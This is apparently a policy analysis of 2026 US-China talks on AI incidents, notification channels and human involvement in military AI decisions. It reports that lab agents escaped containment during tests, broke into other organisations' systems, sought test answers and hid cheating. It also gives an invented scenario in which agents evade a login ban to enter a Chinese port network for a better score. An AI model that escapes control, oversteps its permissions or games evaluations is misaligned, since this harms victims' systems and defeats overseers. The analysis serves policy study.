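Someone would also have to act on the alerts. In June, OpenAI's staff had enough information to stop the test but decided not to. A joint framework would therefore need a rule for when a lab must shut down its agents, or at least when it must tell someone else.

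Cloud companies would have to help because labs cannot see what their open-weight models do on rented servers. A cloud company can see which customer is using its servers and where the traffic goes, though often not what the traffic is for. In the wiki case, outsiders could trace much of the activity to Azure but could not prove whose account it was, which Microsoft could presumably have looked up. To identify such accounts routinely, cloud companies would have to search their customers' traffic for signs of agents and be free to report what they found, possibly to a foreign government. They would still miss agents that people run on their own machines.

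Governments would need offices that could receive warnings at any hour, and legal powers to get data from companies. They would also have to agree on what counts as suspicious, because an agent testing a company's defences with permission looks a lot like one breaking in.

Each side would have reasons to refuse. A live view of American agents would show Chinese officials how US labs test their models and what those models can do. Washington is unlikely to offer this while it accuses Chinese companies of copying the same models. Beijing would face the same exposure, and it has already objected to safety standards that one country defines alone. Chinese leaders may also see less need for the system. An unnamed person familiar with recent talks told Nikkei that they seemed "overly confident" that their internet firewall would protect them. The firewall filters connections with the outside world,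 so it would do little against agents that escaped a Chinese lab's control inside the country.

The hardest problem is that both states hack each other, as Trump acknowledged in May and Mundie himself has in The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*. A working monitoring system would also detect agents used by intelligence services, so each government would be reporting its own spies. If the two governments exempted those agents, the system would miss some of the most capable attackers, and each side would suspect the other of passing off its operations as accidents. The espionage campaign of 2025, which ran on ordinary Claude accounts, is the kind of activity such a system should catch, and a government behind a campaign like that would have little reason to help build one.

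Asking labs to police themselves avoids most of these difficulties. Each lab would watch its own agents and warn others when something went wrong. This worked well, if late, on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored and contacted the company. Within a day, the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same attack. An American lab and a Chinese victim probably would not compare evidence so readily. The wiki incident also shows that self-policing guarantees little, since the public learned of it from outside researchers.

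### The Carolina Principles

While preparing to discuss AI risks with China, the Trump administration was urging other countries to regulate AI as little as possible. At a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, it promoted a set of non-binding guidelines called the Carolina Principles. Michael Kratsios told delegates that countries should not write entirely new regulations for AI and should make rules only for "novel" situations, Rozen and Whittington reported. He told journalists the same day that China had signed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all G20 members had endorsed the document by the end of the meeting (The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026).

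*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) is milder than the speeches and does not mention AI by name. It calls for members to apply existing rules where they can and to make new ones only for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. It supports voluntary international cooperation and the sharing of best practices, and leaves members to develop their own policies. Reuters called China's signature a rare show of alignment with the United States on technology, but signing committed China to very little and did not require it to repeal any of its detailed AI rules.

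TNW concluded that the American position was consistent in Washington's own terms, because a voluntary channel between two governments is not a set of rules. The text of the principles supports this. It also leaves room for new law on runaway agents, since hundreds of agents breaking into a company together is a new kind of problem for regulators.

In practice the two positions are harder to reconcile. A government can warn another country about an escaped agent only if the company responsible has told it, and in the United States such disclosure was voluntary. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog Midas Project, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events and should be extended. Washington could require labs to report such incidents to the government and still comply with the Carolina Principles, but this would go against the administration's message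 in Chapel Hill, and real-time monitoring would go against it much more.

The inconsistency may also have had a bureaucratic cause. Lutnick led the AI discussions at the G20 meeting, while Bessent was in charge of the talks with China. The Commerce Department and Kratsios's office were also at odds behind the scenes in Chapel Hill, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026).

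### New York, 20 September

Few analysts expected much from the first meeting. Kyle Chan told Nikkei that his expectation was "very low", pointing to Washington's long list of grievances. Paul Triolo told Reuters it was "now or never" for the two countries, but he saw an obstacle in the leading US labs, which take a harder line on China than the rest of the industry. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, thought a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start. Jacob Stokes of CNAS saw some room for exchanging information about incidents.

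On 8 September, days before the meeting, three US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the charge groundless. The Los Angeles Times reported that senior American officials doubted anyone could verify or enforce an agreement, and that the administration was still divided over whether to negotiate at all.

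Bessent was friendlier. He said in a statement that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks and keep the two countries' AI systems from splitting apart (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He expected the discussions to cover both open-weight and closed models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wanted Trump to go further at the coming summit. She said in WYSO's *Defining global leadership in AI at Trump-Xi summit* (2026) that he should make disruptive intrusions into civilian infrastructure a red line, and that hotlines for AI incidents would be a practical way to avoid miscalculation.

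Bessent, joined by US trade representative Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The agenda covered trade, rare earths and AI. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI Dialogue now existed and might meet again in two months. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), he also said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying the other side of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

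The Chinese account was much less detailed. Below the headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on the subject, which says only that the two sides "also" held such dialogues. It mentions neither notification nor any particular risk. The American proposal had grade 2 support that day because a named official had described it, but neither side had put it in writing.

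Four days later China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, where Washington had tried to keep export controls out of the discussion. Holding the new dialogue under the trade mechanism made AI part of a negotiation in which Beijing can bring up tariffs and chips. The ministry said the negotiators had reached several points of consensus on trade, but it listed no result on AI.

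The national security threshold in Bessent's proposal would limit what the two sides tell each other about agents. A strict reading could exclude both of the incidents that had made the subject urgent. The German wiki incident threatened nobody's national security, and the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified either, since the agents took limited data from a private company. It is also hard to judge how serious such an incident is at the start, when a warning would be most useful.

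Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the system could become the first US-China mechanism made specifically for AI crises, and that the two countries would only have to accept that they share vulnerabilities, not trust each other first. It would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Bessent had described none of these, although the two presidents agreed later that week to set up an incident channel.

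Earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, thought the notification system would be easy to achieve but questioned whether the two governments would use it well. He also noted that it had no role for private companies. Security staff at two companies had worked out where the July attack on Hugging Face came from.

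## The Washington summit of September 2026 and the channel for AI incidents

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026 and talked with Trump in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes on the 24th. For the first time since Lima, both governments then published matching results on AI: a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Neither government explained in its text how the channel will work.

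### The two written outcomes

The White House published its fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its list of eight results the next day. AI is the seventh item on the Chinese list, between an item on cooperation against drugs and one on two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The main American passage on AI, quoted in The Korea Times, and the Chinese passage are each three sentences long. They match almost word for word, which suggests that officials agreed on the wording together.

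| | White House fact sheet, AI passage | Chinese foreign ministry, point 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
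| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Nothing |
| Agents, cyberattacks, offensive use | Nothing | Nothing |
| Definition of an incident, threshold for reporting one | Nothing | Nothing |

Both the dialogue and the channel have grade 4 support. The dialogue had arguably reached grade 5 already, since it had met in New York on 20 September, but the two sides had only agreed to establish the channel.

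At Woodside in 2023, the White House wrote only of the risks of advanced AI. The dialogue now covers "risks and benefits", which is closer to what China wanted then and gives Chinese officials an opening to bring up chips and access to American models.

Both texts also omit the national security threshold that Bessent had proposed in New York and refer only to incidents. The negotiators may have widened the channel on purpose or left the question for later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

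A week after the summit, Bessent told Axios that his talks with He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as non-state actors who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). This appears to be the first time a named official of either country said that agents had come up in the talks. His statement puts agents at grade 2, because China has not confirmed it and neither government has put it in writing. The word "uncontrolled" leaves out agents that a government deliberately sends into the other country's networks.

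### What the two presidents said

A few hours before the talks, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said this was also China's position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the government would encourage AI and watch it closely through the department, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

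The Justice Department is an odd safeguard against runaway agents. Prosecutors act after a crime, and US law on computer intrusion generally requires them to show that a person broke in knowingly or on purpose. When a company loses track of its agents, there may be no such person. Prosecutors can charge foreign hackers, but they rarely get to try those who work for the Chinese state.

Xi told reporters at the White House that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good" and to keep it under human control, Mint reported. In the Chinese readout of the closed talks, quoted by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi goes a little further, proposing that the two sides jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI and draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. The second proposal sounds like another complaint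 about export controls.

According to the same readout, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen their cooperation on it. That is hard to reconcile with his post that morning. The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning, so the more cooperative version of Trump's position comes from Beijing.

Trump said that China also wanted to leave AI where it was. If he meant domestic rules, he was wrong, because China already regulates algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content. He may well have been right if he meant binding limits agreed between the two countries, since Xi called for none in Washington and a general commitment to human control does not require them.

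Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observes that Xi's words closely resembled those of speakers at the UN Security Council a day earlier. Xi may not have borrowed them, since China had accepted "human control" over nuclear decisions in Lima two years before. But the phrase let him appear the more responsible of the two leaders without committing China to anything specific.

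The American and Chinese accounts also differ on what to call the technology. Trump wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the term super intelligence, and the White House fact sheet presents it as agreed. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to AFP's *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. A foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), and the ministry continued to write "AI". The White House presented the term as a joint decision, while China regards it as American usage, which is a reason for caution about any other result that appears only in the American text.

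The name could cause practical problems if officials ever write rules for the channel. Many researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, but no such system caused the summer's incidents.

### The appeals at the Security Council

The Security Council had met on 23 September, the day Xi arrived. It had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France, which held the presidency that month, invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, along with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

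Dario Amodei of Anthropic named two global dangers, misuse of AI models and loss of control over them. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported that he wanted the UN Security Council to begin with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop common tests for models and ways to verify one another's promises. He also called for international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments and companies to share incident reports quickly. Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026) quoted his warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI".

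Bengio criticized the companies more harshly. He told ambassadors that the companies' agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed answers to hide their cheating, and that a human who did the same would be committing crimes. He rejected the argument that competition leaves the companies no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Bessent came close to agreeing. When Axios asked him about executives who fear losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

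Michael Kratsios, the American representative at the meeting, opposed any global regulatory scheme and wanted the UN to limit itself to sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express. After the summit, Kratsios defended the new dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

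Incident reporting was thus the one request from the companies that the two governments partly met that week. It was also the easiest to meet, because a phone line does not slow anyone's research, while the verification that Amodei wants would require each government to let the other examine its AI industry. Roytburg points out that Amodei's testing proposals also suit large companies, which can afford testing more easily than small ones. That is a fair reason to scrutinize the details of a testing regime, but it has little bearing on whether governments should warn each other about runaway agents.

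While the Council was meeting, Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached files that were not public. Australia is a close American ally, so nobody suspected Washington of ordering the intrusion. A Chinese ministry that found the same agent in its files would have had much more reason to suspect Washington.

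### What an incident channel has to settle

Before the summit, four people familiar with the American proposal told Politico that it was simpler than it sounded. One said it only meant that Bessent and He Lifeng could contact each other, with no formal body of experts, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習會前美拋AI通報機制*, a Taiwanese summary of the Politico article. Another called the proposal nonsense. Bessent described it as a way for the two sides to stay in touch, especially when something happens.

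In early October he told Axios that he still planned to propose the notification process and thought Beijing would agree. The most likely explanation is that the two sides had agreed on a line but not on the procedures for using it, which would determine whether the line is useful.

The two governments would first need to define an incident. A definition based on damage is easy to write, but officials seldom know how much damage there is in the first hours. A definition based on behaviour would cover any agent that leaves the systems its operator has assigned to it, and would have produced several reports in 2026 alone. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has confirmed that its agents played a part in an incident at RubyGems in May, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose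 hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a third possibility, in which one government warns the other when an autonomous system has done something that could look like an attack.

This last definition fits the purpose best, because mistaken retaliation is the danger that a phone call can most easily prevent. The two sides could agree to report any agent that enters a computer in the other country without permission, however little it does there. Like Mundie's monitoring proposal, such an agreement would also cover the agents of their own intelligence services.

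Some cases would be hard to place under any of these rules. Bessent told Axios about an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Nobody had attacked anything. Beijing would want to know about such a leak, but an American official probably would not consider it an AI incident worth a call.

The governments must also decide who is responsible for detecting incidents. "Notification" suggests that the country the agents came from gives the warning. But in the summer's cases, victims and outsiders often noticed before the company did, and the company before its government. American reviews of new models are voluntary, and they would not reveal what a lab's agents are doing at a given time. The channel therefore has to work at least as well for a government asking whether the other country's agents are responsible as for one admitting that its own are.

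How quickly the two sides need to respond to an incident depends on how fast the agents work. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, or one every 25 seconds on average. At that rate, the agents could take about 7,000 more actions while one side waited two days for an answer. The two sides could reasonably ask for confirmation of receipt within an hour and a full answer some hours later. Duty officers can meet those deadlines, unlike two senior politicians who have other jobs and work in capitals twelve or thirteen hours apart.

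The victim would also have to share evidence, including at least the times of the intrusion, the network addresses it came from and the names of any accounts the intruders created. Even this would show the other government which systems are weak. The country of origin would face a worse choice, because the most convincing proof of an accident is the full record of the agents' actions and written reasoning. That record would reveal how capable the model is and provide good training data for distilling it.

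The most difficult part is telling a runaway swarm from a state attack, because the victim can see what an intruder does but usually only the sender knows its purpose. Runaway agents may do things that would be odd for spies. OpenAI's runaway agents, for example, looked for answers to test questions and left notes for one another. But a spy agency could instruct its agents to behave the same way. An intruder's tools would not settle the question either, since the 2025 espionage campaign ran on ordinary Claude accounts and mostly public software.

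### An agent swarm in a Chinese port: an invented example

Suppose a lab in California is testing 500 agents on container-shipping problems. The agents are allowed to read web pages but not to log in to any site. A few find a way around this restriction, work out that a port operator in Ningbo, on China's east coast, holds data that would help them score well, and tell the others. At 6 p.m. on a September Friday in Washington, which is 6 a.m. on Saturday in China, they enter the operator's network with a password that an employee had reused on another site.

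Two hours later, 80 agents are inside, creating accounts for one another and copying timetables. By hour 4, their requests have overloaded the scheduling system, and the cranes have stopped. By hour 6, the port's security staff have found the new accounts, traced the traffic to servers that an American cloud company rents out, and called the authorities in Beijing.

Nobody at the lab has noticed anything. It looks serious in Beijing because someone using American servers has just gained lasting access to the port, which the Chinese navy would need in a war. US officials reacted similarly when they found Volt Typhoon in American water plants.

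| Hour | Without a channel | With a channel that works |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Chinese officials suspect an American agency | A Chinese duty officer calls an American one and sends times, addresses and account names |
| 8 | China's embassy asks the State Department, where the night staff know nothing | The American officer confirms receipt, says the source is still unknown, and asks the cloud company who rents the servers |
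| 12 | Beijing takes the answer for a denial; a Chinese cyber unit breaks into the rented servers to see who is behind them | The cloud company identifies the lab, whose staff find that their agents are in the port |
| 14 | The lab detects the Chinese unit and reports a foreign attack to the US government | The lab stops the agents at a time the Americans have announced to Beijing |
| 18 | Each government believes the other attacked first, and their cyber forces prepare a response | The lab hands over a list of stolen passwords and new accounts; the port closes them and restarts the cranes |
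| 30 | The lab discovers its own agents in the logs and calls its lawyers | The two governments exchange a short written account |
| 48 | Beijing has accused Washington in public, and few people there will believe the lab's explanation | Investigators are still arguing about compensation |

The right-hand column is optimistic because it depends on a cloud company identifying a customer in the middle of a Friday night, and on the lab having someone awake who can recognise its agents and switch them off. With a delay like OpenAI's in July, the American officer would have nothing to report at hour 48, though even an honest "we are looking" might keep the Chinese unit out of the rented servers for a while.

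When the intrusion stops at hour 14, exactly when the Americans said it would, Beijing knows that they have found whoever controls the agents. It still doesn't know whether the intrusion was an accident, since an intelligence agency could also stop its agents on time. The list of passwords and accounts is better evidence of an accident, because a spy agency would be reluctant to hand over every means of access it had gained. Chinese investigators would still have to search the network themselves to make sure the list was complete.

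Suppose the same agents belonged to the NSA. At hour 8 the American duty officer would probably still reply that the source was unknown, and might believe it. If the agency then kept quiet, the call would only have warned it that China had noticed. The agency could also pass the operation off as a lab's mistake, which might work once. But if Beijing found out, it would have little reason to believe the next American who reported a real accident, and Washington would be in the same position if China did this. The channel thus gives both governments a modest reason not to disguise attacks as accidents, but no reason to stop attacking.

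A line between Bessent and He Lifeng alone would have worked less well. The Chinese call at hour 7 would have reached Bessent at one in the morning, and he would have had to find out which agency, cloud company and lab to contact. The line would still have been better than an embassy's call to the State Department, because the two men know each other and can get others to act.

### How earlier lines and agreements fared

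The two countries have tried direct lines before. In 1997, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on a secure telephone link between the presidents, according to *What’s the US–China AI ‘hotline’ that Trump plans to pitch* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera article. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang did not speak to Clinton for about a week. The equipment was in place, but the Chinese leadership did not want to talk while it was deciding how to respond.

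A telephone line between the two defence ministries followed in 2008. It allows each side 48 hours to respond, which may be enough for a dispute over a naval exercise but would be too slow for the first day in Ningbo. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart, and Beijing declined.

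Such silences may have causes other than bad faith. Chinese ministers have less freedom than American ones to improvise before the leadership has settled on a position, and Beijing has often withheld contact when angry. These problems would matter more for a line between two politicians than for a technical desk that exchanges network addresses, where they would matter little if staff had permission in advance to answer.

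The closest precedent is the cyber agreement of September 2015, which Xi and Barack Obama announced during an earlier state visit. They agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to benefit its own companies. The agreement did not cover spying for a government's own purposes. The two sides also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. They set up a dialogue between ministers to review those answers, and a hotline for problems in handling the requests.

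At first the agreement seemed to work. The US security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military and to American pressure, including criminal charges against Chinese officers. The ministers' dialogue lapsed during Trump's first term. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, and the Justice Department charged two hackers it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. There is hardly any public record of the hotline's use, so it is hard to tell whether it ever settled a case.

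In one respect the 2015 agreement was more ambitious than anything in the 2026 texts, because it prohibited specific conduct by both governments. The United States could therefore accuse China of breaking it, rather than complain about hacking in general. The incident channel has no such rule behind it, so a government could breach it only by failing to answer, not by sending agents into the other's networks.

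On the other hand, the new channel may last longer because it requires less of governments. The 2015 agreement required China to give up an activity that had benefited its companies, whereas a government gives up nothing by reporting an accident it did not want.

The two militaries also promised at the summit to conclude their memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the plan to speed up this work to both governments. The promise does not mention AI. In the Ningbo example, the cyber forces preparing a response at hour 18 would belong to the two militaries, but the people who might know that the incident was an accident would be on a line between trade officials. Someone in each capital would have to pass the message from the trade officials to the military, and neither text assigns anyone to do this.

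## The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 and human involvement in military decisions

On 10 November 2026, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted the AI Dialogue to let officials exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also wanted them to have a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The aim, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

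This list suits accidents better than deliberate attacks, but testing before release is not enough to prevent all accidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped during a test, and most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Comparing tests would help with such cases only if the experts also compared how labs contain models during testing.

Bessent also spoke only of serious incidents, but neither government's September text contains that restriction. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

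### Whether the dialogue met in November

In September, both governments promised another exchange by November. The Taiwanese news site UDN later reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that they had settled on 27 November and that their staffs were working out the agenda and list of participants, partly online, under the same trade mechanism as before. The article names no official as the source for the date and gives no location or leaders for the talks. There is no confirmed record that the session took place.

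The AI Dialogue is separate from the similarly named "U.S.-China Political Dialogue" held in Beijing on 12 November, where the head of the Communist Party's International Department spoke to guests from US political parties, business and think tanks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes a discussion of US-China relations in general and does not mention AI.

The two presidents had many other subjects to discuss in Shenzhen and are very unlikely to have compared methods for testing models. But Washington might also count their conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue.

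### What Trump and Xi said

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Earlier that day, Trump had told the other leaders that super intelligence (SI) was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

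Bloomberg quoted the adjective as "robust", but several other outlets have "globalist", which also fits better with what Trump said after seeing Xi. A president who opposes only globalist regulation can still make a deal with one other country or sign a law at home, while opposing robust regulation would rule out much more.

The Chinese account of Xi and Trump's meeting has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bloomberg's report, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, described this as a pledge by both sides. In Xinhua's English text it is Xi's request, and Trump's quoted remarks are about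 relations in general and Taiwan. The text does record an agreement to draw up an "action plan" for a stable relationship.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some limits on AI, at least minimal ones, would be good. Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times).

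At the White House on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Trump's tone had changed since September, when he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". NPR pointed to growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. His party had also just lost both chambers of Congress. Either could have made him more cautious about AI, but he gave neither as a reason.

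### The understanding on military decisions

Bessent, who had sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, reported the only specific result. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

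The understanding has grade 2 support, because a named official described it but neither government has published it as an outcome of the meeting. The United States had released no account of the talks when Bloomberg and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA wrote about them on 20 November. The Epoch Times asked the White House about the agreement but had received no reply before publication. The closest thing to an American text is an X post by the White House's rapid-response account quoting Bessent's interview. The following week, VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the understanding.

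China's silence is harder to interpret. Xinhua's account and one in Global Times (2026) do not mention military decisions, but both appeared on 19 November, before Bessent spoke. No Chinese official is known to have confirmed the understanding since. Xi's call for human control is consistent with it, but he had used much the same phrase in Washington in September, when nobody reported a military agreement.

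One part of Bessent's sentence covers "any" military decision, which would include choosing a route for a supply truck, but it calls only for humans to be "involved", and a person who switches a system on is involved in some sense. Under this wording, the AI makes the decision and a human takes part, whereas the Lima statement of 2024 requires human "control over the decision" to use nuclear weapons. The other part of the sentence is stricter and forbids autonomy altogether, but it applies only to "major" actions.

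The narrow half would be unnecessary if the broad half were as strict as it sounds. Bessent may have meant that a human must take some part in every decision and personally make the major ones, or he may have meant only major actions and overstated the point at first. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This version combines the weaker parts of both halves, since it covers only major operations and requires only that a human be involved. It also applies only to the launch, so software could choose every target once a person had ordered an offensive.

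### Four test cases

| Case | Broad half: humans involved in any military decision | Narrow half: no autonomy in major actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a nuclear weapon | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A drone strike on one truck | Covered, but releasing the drone may count as involvement | Probably too small | Unclear |
| An agent's intrusion into a power grid | Covered if a military unit runs the agent | Covered if it causes a large blackout; doubtful if it only plants code | Unclear |
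| An agent gathering intelligence | Covered only if spying counts as a military decision | Too small in most cases | Mostly not covered |

A nuclear launch is clearly a major military action, but Biden and Xi had already agreed in writing that humans must control the decision, so Bessent's wording adds something only if it covers the steps before a launch. For instance, an AI system might judge that a satellite image shows incoming missiles. On a strict reading of "any military decisions", a person would have to check that judgment, but neither government has suggested this. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen and agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. NPR found no other outcome from that meeting.

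Suppose an officer releases a drone over a road, set to destroy any fuel truck it finds. The officer has decided to attack fuel trucks, but the software selects which one to hit and when. The officer is involved in the attack as a whole, but no human takes part in choosing the specific target.

It is also difficult to say when a strike becomes major. Destroying one truck is not a major strike, but a thousand drones that each destroy a truck could stop an army without any person or machine having made a major decision. The target can matter more than the weapon, since a small drone that sank a patrol boat near Taiwan could start a war.

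To attack a power grid, an agent first has to break in and then, usually, plant code that can cut the power later. A blackout across a large city would be a major action by almost any standard, so a human would have to be involved in triggering it. The break-in does no visible damage, and either government could call it preparation rather than a major action. US officials believe Volt Typhoon has reached this stage in American power grids and water plants.

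The agent might also exceed its orders. If told only to stay hidden, it might shut down a monitoring system to avoid discovery and cause an outage that nobody had ordered. A rule that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous" would then have to affect how the agent is built. For example, the agent could lack access to the controls that cut the power until an officer granted it. Agents that escaped from a company's lab and got into the same grid would fall outside the understanding, because no armed force had decided anything, and would be a matter for the incident channel instead.

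The 2025 espionage campaign would have passed the test, because people chose its targets and approved its break-ins, and copying files from a few organisations is not usually a major military action.

The word "military" also probably does not cover spying. The NSA belongs to the US Defense Department, while China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian body. Read literally, the understanding would restrict the main US electronic spying agency more than its Chinese rival, which Washington surely did not intend. An agent's findings can still shape a major decision. If an agent labels a building as a command post and an officer approves the strike ten seconds later, a human is involved, but the agent has done most of the judging.

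### The case for defined limits

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council worries about that last possibility. He supports the general idea of the understanding, but told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. Requiring a person to approve each step slows those decisions, so commanders at war have a reason to make approval a formality. Liao expects fatal mistakes to recur until one is so bad that governments have to reconsider.

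He also sees a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, and wants experts to do "this homework before paying a terrible price". Officials from both countries could begin with cases like the four above. For each, they could say which decision a person has to make and what information and time that person needs, without revealing how any weapon works.

However, both militaries have reasons to keep the limits vague. An opponent who knows that a drone may not attack without approval will try to jam its radio link. Publishing a threshold for "major" actions would also reveal to each side what the other's machines may do below it. This is an argument for discussing the limits privately between officers rather than in the AI Dialogue.

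### Their record on autonomous weapons

Neither country's record suggests that it was about to accept a strict rule. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so any large military power can block a result. Separate summits on military AI, held since 2023, produce voluntary declarations.

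| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| UN talks in Geneva | Opposes a new treaty | Supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defines narrowly |
| The Hague summit, February 2023 | Endorsed the call to action | Endorsed it |
| US declaration on military AI, 2023 | Launched it | Did not join |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2023 | Voted for | Abstained |
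| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Endorsed the declaration | Did not |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Did not endorse the declaration | Did not |

China defines the weapons it would ban so narrowly that it leaves out nearly every weapon an army would want, although its position sounds the stricter of the two. In 2018 it described them as weapons that are lethal, operate without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately and can learn to do things their makers did not expect. The drone that hunts fuel trucks would be outside the ban if its operator could recall it. The ban would cover only use, so China could go on developing these weapons.

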